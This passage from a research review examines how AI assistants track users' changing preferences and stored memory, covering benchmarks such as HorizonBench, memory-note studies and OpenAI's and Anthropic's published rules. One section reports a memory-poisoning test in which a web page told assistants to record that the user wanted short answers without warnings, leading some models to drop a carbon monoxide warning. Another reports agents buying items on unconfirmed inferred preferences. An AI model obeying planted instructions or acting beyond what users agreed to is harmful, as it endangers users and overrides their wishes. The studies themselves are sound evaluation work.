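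Li and colleagues counted a shift when between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, up or down. Suppose a participant's ratings are 6, 5, 2, 4, 3 and 6 before she starts an evening class, and 3, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 6 afterwards. Two ratings moved by three points, so this counts as a shift. By this definition, shifts followed 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings (95% confidence interval 13.2–21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

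The figure depends heavily on how large a move has to be:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events followed by a shift |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these moves are probably noise, because people do not always give the same answer to the same item. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving by three points for reasons unrelated to the event, about 17.5% of events would still meet the definition. An average of 2.2 ratings would have moved in those cases, compared with 2.61 in the survey. The extra clustering could mean that events really changed related preferences, but a participant who answered one survey carelessly would also produce it.

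The surveys recorded which events participants had cancelled or postponed, but Li and colleagues left these out of their estimate and do not report how often ratings moved around them. Cancelled events would have made a natural comparison, because if ratings moved almost as often when an event was cancelled, the events that took place could not explain much of the change. The 17.5% is therefore the share of events followed by large shifts, and the share that caused such shifts could be much smaller.

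Participants also predicted their own future ratings at every survey. Li and colleagues released these forecasts without reporting how accurate they were. They cite economic research on projection bias, the tendency to expect one's future tastes to be more like one's present tastes than they will be. If participants had this bias, they would have predicted less change in their ratings than actually occurred. Users with the same bias would struggle to tell an assistant in advance how a new job would change what they want from the assistant.

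The survey does not measure change in broad values. It had no validated values questionnaire, and even the items closest to Schwartz's values, such as "Helping others at personal cost", were single ratings. Participants had also picked the six preferences behind the 17.5% figure because an event might affect those preferences. Somebody who starts a demanding job may stop liking crowded restaurants without caring any less about excitement. Age differences in PVQ scores also suggest that values change slowly over decades, so thirteen weeks is a short time to look for change.

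The results don't contradict PRISM-X either, where most people still endorsed their wishes after two years, because those wishes were more general. The participants also differed. In Li and colleagues' survey, 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and almost all were under 40, so the survey's rate may not apply to the wider public.

### Simulated users with a known history

Real chat logs do not record when or why a preference changed, so researchers cannot grade a model's answers against them. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding the changes first and generating the conversations afterwards. Their program gives each simulated user linked preferences, so a change of diet, for example, can affect the choice of restaurants. Language models then write six months of conversation for each user, averaging about 4,300 turns.

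Each life event in a user's history has a 15% chance of changing her preferences, a rate based on the survey. When one does, a language model generates the event and new values for two to five connected preferences. The user then mentions the event in a short conversation without stating what she now prefers. In some histories, later conversations also express the new preference, so not every question depends on the event alone.

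The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users. Each question shows a message from the user and five possible replies that suit different preferences. In 59% of the questions, the user's preference has changed, and one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference. A model that chooses this reply may have retained what the user said earlier but failed to account for the change.

In one published example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia asks for support after a breakup in September. She tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen, not lecture, and asks for more stories and imagery. Her restaurant then has a fire and the community helps to rebuild it, and in November she wins a national heritage award. Over this period, the program changes her preferred kind of reply from stories to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks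 for "a confidence jolt". The replies are:

| Reply | Preference it suits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An imagined scene in which she recalls an earlier success | Stories | Old preference |
| Three steps for the debate, to write on one card | Step-by-step plans | Correct |
| Questions for her to reflect on | Reflective questions | Wrong |
| Quick tips on posture, pace and where to look | Short lists of tips | Wrong |
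| A suggestion to breathe together, with reassurance | Free-flowing empathy | Wrong |

A practical plan is a reasonable guess for someone who has just rebuilt a business, but the story would also be a natural way to give her confidence. She might still like stories in general and want a plan only because the debate is tomorrow. *PairPref* (2026) tests the separate skill of setting aside a preference that is still valid.

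About three quarters of the simulated conversations are designed to involve emotional support, storytelling or romance, so they resemble chats with an AI companion more than Dana's requests for help with emails. Models could perform differently on office work.

### Results for 25 models

Each model read the history and chose a reply. Guessing would give 20%.

| Model | All questions | Preference changed | Preference unchanged |
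|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 46.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Average of 25 models | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% |

All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but by less than three points on average, so most of the difficulty does not come from the change. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) offers one explanation for the low scores on unchanged preferences. Across 16 systems and 1,000 preferences, models often recalled a preference accurately when asked but failed to act on it in their answers.

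When a preference had changed, models' wrong answers also matched the old preference more often than chance would predict. If the models had chosen evenly among the four wrong replies, 25% of their errors would have matched it. Every model exceeded that, with an average of 29.2% and a maximum of 37.8%.

The results behind that average varied widely depending on which of three language models wrote the histories. For histories by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied more than half of the questions. Nearly all of the extra wrong answers matching old preferences in the main results therefore come from o3's histories. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences was more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three.

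### How the filter lowers the scores

A model could sometimes answer a question correctly just by picking the reply that suits the user's latest message. To remove such questions, Li and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered incorrectly. 9.4% of the candidates passed.

This filter explains how ten of the 25 models could score below chance. A model that ignores the history and always picks the reply that best suits the latest message would sometimes be right by luck on unfiltered questions. The filter removes the questions it would get right this way, so the model could score well below 20%. GPT-5's score of 13.5% does not mean that it would misjudge a real user's preferences 86.5% of the time.

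Li and colleagues tested the effect of their strict filter, which kept only questions that all five models had failed, by also accepting questions that three or four had failed. Average accuracy rose by about 12 points to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The average gap between changed and unchanged preferences remained at 2.5 points. The share of wrong answers that matched the old preference rose to 54.3%, compared with 38.2% on the baseline o3 questions. The strict filter exaggerates how often models fail, but it does not create their tendency to choose answers that match old preferences. It may even hide some of that tendency by keeping questions where models are especially likely to choose a different wrong answer.

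Shortening the delay did not solve the problem either. When users had last expressed the preference within the previous 14 days, instead of at least 30 days earlier, accuracy rose slightly to 31.4% on unchanged preferences. It was 25.7% on changed ones, a larger difference than in the main test. Forgetting over a long history therefore does not fully explain the problem.

### Stated and implied changes

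The most informative test asked two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences. In one condition, the models read the full history. In another, they read only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. This cut the median input from about 117,000 tokens to 5,300. A third condition added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

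| Questions and input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| All 200, relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| All 200, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| 109 where the event was the only evidence | 20.2% | 51.4% |
| The same 109, with the change stated | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| 91 with a later expression of the new preference | 35.2% | 65.9% |
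| The same 91, with the change stated | 51.6% | 75.8% |

Removing thousands of irrelevant turns did not help, so the models were not simply failing to find the right conversations. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 38.0% of its answers and Gemini 4 Argon in 23.5%, which accounted for more than half of each model's errors. This bias toward the old preference is much stronger than the average for the 25 older models, although the questions were different.

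Both models did better when the user stated the change, especially when the life event was the only other evidence. The gain held on questions from histories written by Gemini 3 Flash instead of o3, where it was 24 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Gemini 4 Argon.

The added sentence could also have made the question easier by sharing words with the correct reply. To check this, Li and colleagues wrote paraphrases that conveyed the new preference without naming it, and an irrelevant sentence in which the user mentioned the event and said she had cleared out her email inbox. They tested both on 195 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra gained 16.9 points from the paraphrases and nothing from the irrelevant sentence, so it had used the information about the change.

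The result for Gemini 4 Argon is less clear. Its accuracy rose 6.7 points with the paraphrase and 4.6 with the irrelevant sentence, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Perhaps the second mention of the event was enough to make the model account for the change. An explicit statement raised its accuracy by less than six points compared with the irrelevant sentence.

GPT-6 Astra still failed about half of the questions after the user had stated her new preference. Some of those errors may come from unclear replies among the ones it chose from. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read 5,000 replies one at a time, each identified the intended preference about 82% of the time. But GPT-6 Astra chose the reply that matched the old preference in 24.5% of its answers to these questions, nearly as often as the other three wrong replies combined.

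### Whether an event determines the new preference

Li and colleagues asked people to infer the user's new preference in 60 questions, because a model cannot fairly be blamed for missing a change that the event does not imply. Three annotators per question saw the user's profile, her old preference and what she had said about the event, then chose one of five possible preferences. The majority chose the intended one for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70.0%. On questions where the event was the only evidence of the change, the majority was right 83.3% of the time.

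Nobody attempted the full questions, so this figure is not a human score on the benchmark. Li and colleagues thought it unreasonable to ask people to read a history the length of a 400-page book for each question. The annotators went straight to the relevant conversation and chose between short descriptions of preferences, whereas models chose between complete replies. Also, all 60 preferences had changed, so an annotator who noticed this could rule out the old preference.

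On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the intended answer, the 25 older models averaged 29.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and 57.1% when the user stated the change, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% and 83.3%. Ambiguous events may therefore explain some of Gemini 4 Argon's errors, but not why most models scored so low.

The annotators may also have agreed because the changes fit familiar ideas about people. A language model generated both the event and its effect, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output. In another of the benchmark's examples, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. Most people could guess this, because it fits a familiar idea of chief executives. A real chief executive might want Socratic discussion more than before, since her staff now seldom question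 her. Li and colleagues' survey helped set how often and how much preferences change, but not which preferences follow from which events.

The survey results also suggest caution about inferring changes. Large shifts followed 17.5% of events, and on average 2.61 of the six ratings moved in those cases. A preference that a participant had linked to an event therefore had about an 8% chance of moving as part of such a shift (0.175 × 2.61 / 6). An assistant that replaced a preference after every relevant event would usually be wrong. But most of the benchmark's questions involve a changed preference, so a model that sensibly assumed the realistic rate would lose marks.

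This defence does not apply when the user has already begun to express the new preference, because the model then has evidence from the user's own words. GPT-6 Astra answered only 35.2% of questions about such cases correctly, compared with 65.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. The 25 older models were also no more accurate overall when a history expressed the new preference more often than the old one.

When the only evidence that a preference has changed is an event in the user's life, it may be better for the assistant to ask than to infer. After Dana starts the new job, her assistant could ask whether she still wants it to challenge her plans. It would need to ask only about preferences that would change the answer it is about to give.

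### Errors after an explicit change

Models can also answer with an old preference after the user has plainly replaced it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models repeated updates to the same piece of information and asked for its current value. In one of their dialogues, a user prefers to learn visually and later says she prefers reading. Near the end, she mentions that the visual style no longer applies. When asked for her latest preference, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual".

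The number of updates affected accuracy more than the length of the text did. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long inputs that contained no changes, but its accuracy fell as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 errors, it returned an old value of the right item.

Guo and colleagues traced many of these errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of the text influences its next word. A simple classifier could usually recover the current value from the model's internal state even when the answer was wrong. The model still had the information but gave too much weight to the old values. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of copying a value equals the attention it receives:

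log (P(current) / P(old)) = (s_current − s_old) / T

Here s is a value's attention score, and T controls how strongly score differences affect the result. If the right-hand side is 0.69, the current value gets twice as much attention as any one old value. With a single old value, the chance of copying the current one is 2/3. With four equally strong old values, the chance falls to 2/6, or 1/3, because the current value gets more attention than each old value but less than all four combined.

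More capable models handle simple updates much better. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Later models still failed on harder histories. After 2,048 logged operations in a warehouse or software-release system, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt included the final state. Users rarely revise a preference hundreds of times, so these results matter more for agents that manage records than for Dana's settings.

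The contrast with *HorizonBench* may be due to the different tasks. Guo and colleagues mostly asked models for the current value directly, while Li and colleagues required them to choose a reply that suited it. *Know It, Act on It* found that a model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. A developer who checks an assistant by asking "what does this user prefer now?" could therefore miss the failures that users experience.

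Multiple-choice questions can also hide how often a model falls back on old preferences. On ICF-Bench, another test in which an explicit update reverses an earlier preference, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with and without answer options. But when it wrote its own answers, 82.1% of its errors repeated an old preference, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list. *HorizonBench* uses only multiple choice, so its models might return to old preferences more often in ordinary conversation. This is a guess, because the comparison covers one small model and changes that users stated outright.

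### Searching and taking notes

An assistant often searches past conversations for passages related to the user's question, because processing a full history takes a lot of computation. This works poorly when a change in preference is only implied, since a conversation about a new job may share no words or topic with a later request for encouragement. On *HorizonBench*, a standard keyword search found the conversation about the relevant life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size.

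All four search methods that Li and colleagues tried lowered accuracy for every model tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with keyword search, 42.8% with the most recent turns, and slightly below 42.2% with searches by meaning. With Mem0, a memory system that writes notes as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, about the same as its 19.3% with the full history.

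With better notes, a model could in principle connect the event to the preference in advance. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to read the relevant conversations and write notes of up to 400 words, recording any changed preference and the reason for it. When the models answered from their notes, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. Gemini 4 Argon also chose the old preference in 31.5% of its answers, up from 23.5%. If a model does not recognise a change while taking notes, the notes will lack both the change and the details that might have revealed it later.

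Stored notes can still be better than no record. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests personal agents on how users like to interact with them, agents without memory scored 11.2% on following a changed preference, and agents with memory files still scored only 25.4%. Notes might work better if they kept the life event itself alongside the preferences it could affect, so the assistant could ask the user about those preferences when they next mattered. Li and colleagues did not test such a system.

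## Stored memory and written instructions in deployed assistants

ChatGPT and Claude combine a user's standing instructions with memory that the system writes. The instructions and memory typically reach the model in the same prompt, where the user's own words can look much like the system's conclusions about the user.

### What users can see and change

OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two memory settings in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a diet. The chat history setting lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, so if a user once said she likes Thai food, ChatGPT may mention it when she asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats, and recommends saved memories for anything it should always remember. Users can turn both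 settings off.

OpenAI says that deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a detail completely, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If Dana deleted a note that she puts her career first but kept her chats about pay, ChatGPT could presumably infer the same priority from them again.

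According to AI Toolbox, a third-party guide checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and see the sources behind a personalized reply. But the summary may leave out some details that memory can use, so a user who has approved it may not have checked everything that affects the answers she gets.

Claude offers similar controls. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can search old conversations and carry remembered context into new ones, and that users can review and edit what it has saved. Memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can also choose whether Claude may save sensitive topics. If they allow it, they see a notice each time it does so and can correct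 the note while they still remember the conversation. Claude never stores some subjects, including criminal history and immigration status.

Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* adds that Claude keeps a separate memory for each project. Dana could keep her office work and conversations about her family in separate projects so that her work habits don't shape family advice, but a question about moving for a promotion would belong in both.

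### Who creates the memories

OpenAI's definition of saved memories does not match how most of them arise. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The 80 participants had requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them for research. Fifteen had no entries, so the results describe the other 65.

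The researchers searched the message before each entry for wording such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". They found it for only 84 entries, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, with 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates following a direct command. A word search can miss a request like "from now on, call me Dee", so the real share of requested entries may be a little higher.

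OpenAI also says in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request, so the automatic entries do not break its policy. But because of them, an entry's presence on the list is weak evidence that the user wanted ChatGPT to remember it.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, and its classifications agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Most were probably less intimate, because the category includes ordinary preferences and plans. Of the psychological entries, 73% (about 38% of all entries) recorded a preference, wish or goal. Only 11% (about 6% of all entries) recorded a belief, the group that includes values. A developer who wanted Dana's value profile would still have to infer most of it.

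GPT-4o also classified 7% of the entries as especially sensitive under the GDPR, most often because they concerned health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such information unless the user explicitly asks. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators less often on personal data (74%), so the 7% is a rough estimate.

### Why a grounded entry can be false

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is an average overlap of words:

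overlap = words in the entry that also appear in the user's text / all words in the entry

The overlap was 84% when the researchers searched a user's full history. It fell to 63% with only the current conversation, and to 47% with only the message that triggered the entry. The full history also included earlier memories, so a new entry could count as grounded because it repeated an old one.

Suppose Dana writes, "My sister wants a quiet wedding with no religious ceremony," and ChatGPT saves "User wants a quiet wedding with no religious ceremony." Eight of the entry's nine words appear in her message, an overlap of 89%, but the entry is about the wrong person. Because Dana values tradition highly, it could also be the opposite of what she wants.

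To catch such errors, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the low ratings may be unfair, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT did infer more than the history supported. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is a good guess, but the user could have been choosing music for somebody else.

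An entry can also repeat a user's own words about herself and still mislead. Dana might write in a draft self-review that she thrives under pressure because her manager likes to read that. After one bad weekend, she might say she is sick of her family's holidays. A memory of either remark would be faithful to the conversation, and the researchers' checks would rate it highly because they compared entries with conversations, not with the users themselves. The mistakes models made when they inferred values from a month of chat could pass the same checks.

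### How a suggestion becomes a preference

A short note also tends to omit where it came from. "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks" reads the same whether the user said it, the system inferred it or the assistant suggested it. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an assistant's own suggestions.

In one of their experiments, based on 40 scenarios, an assistant proposed a standing arrangement and the user responded in different ways. After an offer to register her for in-person sessions, for example, the user might answer "Always do that for me", which is explicit acceptance. Or she might write "Email me the schedule and the address", which accepts this registration but says nothing about later ones. Three memory systems then took notes. The table shows how many of the notes they kept about each proposal recorded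 it as a general preference of the user:

| Memory system | Explicit acceptance | Acceptance with a restriction | Implicit acceptance | Proposal ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 83% | 42% | 22% | 10% |
| MemOS | 57% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| LangMem | 84% | 90% | 79% | 77% |
| Average | 75% | 51% | 35% | 30% |

The 75% for explicit acceptance is mostly correct, since those users had agreed to a lasting arrangement. The errors are in the other columns. On average, the systems turned half of the restricted agreements into general preferences and treated implicit acceptance much like no answer. The products differed widely, however. LangMem barely distinguished between the four responses, while Mem0 and MemOS seldom turned an ignored proposal into a preference.

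In a scenario from the researchers' main benchmark, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user did not respond to the suggestion and asked when her passport expired. LangMem saved a preference for author-narrated audiobooks, and when she later wanted another audiobook, all four models tested bought an author-narrated one without checking with her. One model described the purchase as following her preference.

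The full benchmark has 160 scenarios. An agent gets credit for a pair of histories only if it acts without asking in the one where the user accepted the proposal and asks first in the one where she ignored it. No combination of model and memory system got more than 23% of the pairs right. Giving the models the complete conversations instead of notes did not help much. They scored between 3% and 14%, often failing to act on the evidence of who had agreed to what even though they had it.

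They did better when the notes included this information explicitly. DeepSeek-Flash got 4% of the pairs right when it saw only the assistant's proposals, and 43% when a label showed whether the user had accepted each one. With reasoning switched on, the labels raised its score to 73%. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a ledger that records who suggested an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which lines of dialogue support the entry. The agent consults the ledger before any action with real consequences. When DeepSeek-Flash had complete conversations as its memory, the ledger raised its score from 6% to 56%, which still leaves many errors.

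Recording an ambiguous answer in a ledger does not make it clear. A sample of real chatbot conversations from WildChat contained 395 proposals by assistants about how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them, implicitly accepted 41%, ignored 24%, and revised most of the rest. If Dana's assistant drafts a blunt email and she simply sends it, she has accepted that email, but the assistant would have to ask whether she wants the next one to be blunt.

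Switching assistants can also erase the record of where a preference came from. Anthropic lets people import their memory into Claude from another assistant, and supplies a prompt for exporting what the old assistant has stored about them. Unless the export separates what the user said from what the old assistant inferred, Claude will receive both as text the user supplied.

### What a stored preference can remove

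Even a preference the user stated can cause harm when an assistant applies it to a question she did not have in mind. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday decisions. Each came with a few saved facts about the user and two or three critical points a good answer had to include. In one, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator so that it stays dry. The answer should warn her about carbon monoxide.

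Cahyono kept the question and the facts the same and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one condition, the memory said that she "prefers short, simple answers". In another, she had remarked during an unrelated chat that she gets anxious and is hopeless with numbers and forms, and the model had written its own notes about this. In a third, she had asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line telling AI assistants to remember that she wanted short answers without warnings. The table shows how often answers missed at least one critical point:

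| Model | Neutral memory | Stated preference for short answers | Model's note about anxiety and numbers | Preference planted by a web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The stated preference increased omissions in all five models. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing, so the user had no reason to ask for more.

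The evidence about inferred notes is weaker. The user in that condition had never asked for brevity, and the models extended one remark about paperwork to unrelated subjects. But part of the increase in omissions came from having an earlier chat at all. Only DeepSeek clearly left out more than it did after the same chat without the remark.

The planted preference is an extreme case of an assistant losing track of where a memory came from. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the line from the web page as the user's own wish every time. When the user later asked about her generator, Gemini answered only "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line and GPT-6 Luna rarely saved anything like it, so developers can prevent this error.

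A stored preference for short answers also affected the models' answers to twenty questions that depend on the user's values, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The models almost always explained the trade-off when the memory was neutral, but with the stored preference, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of cases and DeepSeek in 33%. Dana might ask for brevity because she is tired of long emails, and then get a one-line answer about the promotion that doesn't mention her parents.

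Stored cues made answers less complete mainly by making them shorter. Across the five models, a stored cue raised the share of incomplete answers by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of equal length. Short answers can still contain the essentials. One 23-word answer from Gemini included a warning to keep the generator away from the house.

The model recovered some of the missing content when it first listed the points the user had to know, without seeing her profile, and then wrote a simple answer that included them. Under a stronger set of cues, in which the user also asked for simplicity, this reduced Gemini's incomplete answers from 68% to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%. A one-line instruction to keep critical information and mention any omissions made nearly all the gaps visible but left most of them unfilled.

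Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and Cahyono, who is not an expert in the 25 subject areas, was the only human reviewer. All five models were inexpensive. It is also unclear how much harm the omissions would do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan based on each answer, about 20–23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the memory contained. GPT-6 Luna could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but a person who has never owned a generator may be unable to.

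### Setting a valid preference aside

A similar problem arises with preferences about what to recommend. *PairPref* tests whether a model can follow a preference in one situation and set the same preference aside in another. One of its simulated users drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one situation she has plenty of credit on her wristband, and in the other she can afford only the self-serve urn.

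The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, based on 45 preferences. Within each pair, the request and the stored memories are identical, and only the circumstances differ. In one test, the model chooses from four replies: one that follows the preference, two that depart from it (one of them openly) and one that is off topic. In the other test, it writes its own answer. A pair counts as a success only if the model handles both situations correctly. Here are the results for five of the eight models:

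| Model | Success when choosing a reply | Success when writing an answer | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Choosing replies at random would succeed on 12.5% of pairs. Most models did far better, so they could often recognise when a preference did not apply. But the answers they wrote themselves usually followed the preference anyway. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply in both coffee situations, but when it wrote its own answer for the user who could afford only the urn, it told her to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

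The two success rates are not directly comparable because the scoring rules differ. For written answers, a language model judged whether the text relied on the preference, and even implicit reliance counted as a failure where the preference did not fit. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as "choose X if alone, but Y if with company". Answers that matched the preference by coincidence explain little of the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, reliance where the preference did not fit averaged between 65 and 84 across six models, and only 8 to 16 when the researchers removed the memories.

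Filtering memories by topic would not solve the problem, because the coffee preference is relevant to a question about coffee in both situations. A classifier given only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of the pairs. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, raised GPT-6 Astra's success with written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still used the preference in both answers 54% of the time.

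Users can also hold different preferences in different contexts. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who wants classical methods in papers with one colleague and computational methods in papers with another. Its benchmark contains 756 simulated histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. The model has to use the user's feedback in the relevant conversations to work out which preference applies.

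Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate of ten models, all from early 2025 or before. It recovered 65% of the details of the right preference, and 49% of the details it proposed were correct. When it received only the conversations from the right context, these figures rose to 85% and 70%. Choosing the wrong context was also the main problem for DeepSeek-R1, accounting for 86% of the 50 poor answers examined. Newer models may do better, but a memory note that leaves out the context would make the task harder for any of them. For example, the note "Prefers classical methods" is true of this researcher for only half of her papers.

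If Dana wants her assistant to challenge her work plans but not her family's customs, a note reading only "likes her assumptions challenged" could lead it to challenge both. She could avoid this by writing the restriction into her instructions, but only if she thinks of it in advance.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often memory systems cause an assistant to apply a preference too widely. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's preference for concise writing might leave out details that the user's team requires in a report. The small model Qwen3-8B let a preference override the task in 25% of cases when it read the full conversation history. The rate was at least 10 percentage points higher with five of the seven memory systems, and reached 57% with SuperMemory. For the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate was 17% with the full history and between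 15% and 22% with the memory systems. A more capable model can apparently avoid most of the errors that memory systems add, but not those it already makes with the full history.

Xiang and colleagues also tried telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. The instruction helped when a memory conflicted with factual evidence, but it lowered accuracy by 13% to 21% on questions where the model should have used the memory. A general warning seems to make the model use even relevant memories less.

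### What the companies' published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should treat users' wishes. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, developers' instructions second, and users' instructions third. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. If Dana's settings count as a user's instruction, she could suspend "challenge my assumptions" for one evening by asking for encouragement.

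The Model Spec also gives inferred wishes a limited role. Users can change some of the model's defaults only by asking explicitly, but "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override others. When a request is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the disruption of asking the user a question. It can often state its assumption and go ahead.

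The Model Spec by default gives no authority to instructions inside web pages, files and other quoted material. This rule covers the line Cahyono planted only while the model is reading the page. Once a memory system has saved the line as the user's preference, a model that follows the rule can no longer tell that it should ignore the line.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on ranking. It asks Claude to consider what a person wants right now, their deeper goal, the standards they expect but don't mention, and their autonomy and wellbeing. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", avoid assuming too much about what people really want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution says that a person who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but that this changes if they have said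 they want to improve their own skills. A user's stated longer-term goal can therefore affect how Claude handles an immediate request.

Neither document says what to do when Dana's written instruction, an automatic note and the pattern of her chats conflict. The Model Spec's rule about later instructions does not resolve the conflict, because it is unclear whether a note the system wrote about her counts as an instruction from her. If it does, a note from yesterday's chat could override a sentence she wrote herself last year. The constitution asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what she wants, but does not specify how much weight to give each source. The model has to decide that, often from a list of notes that doesn't show which ones came from her.

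## Arguments over which source should prevail

If Dana's questionnaire, her written instruction and her chats favour different advice about the promotion, a designer has to decide which of them the assistant should act on. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things an AI system could follow:

| Candidate | What the AI does | A problem Gabriel raises |
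|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take the words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | She may be misinformed or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Somebody has to decide how to correct her actual preferences |
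| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Something can be in her interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Gabriel favours values, because moral principles can combine a person's direction with limits that protect her and others. "Values" here means moral beliefs, not personal goals such as achievement or security. The limits would rule out some advice whatever Dana wanted, but would not determine whether the advice should start with her family or her salary.

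Dana's "challenge my assumptions" is an instruction and also evidence of her intentions. Her chats are evidence of her revealed preferences. Her questionnaire scores fit the list less well, because a high score on tradition is neither a request nor a choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to apply, and defines them as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. Her scores come closer to that definition. None of the three sources measures Dana's interests directly, so an assistant could follow any of them faithfully and still give her bad advice.

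### The person's explicit word

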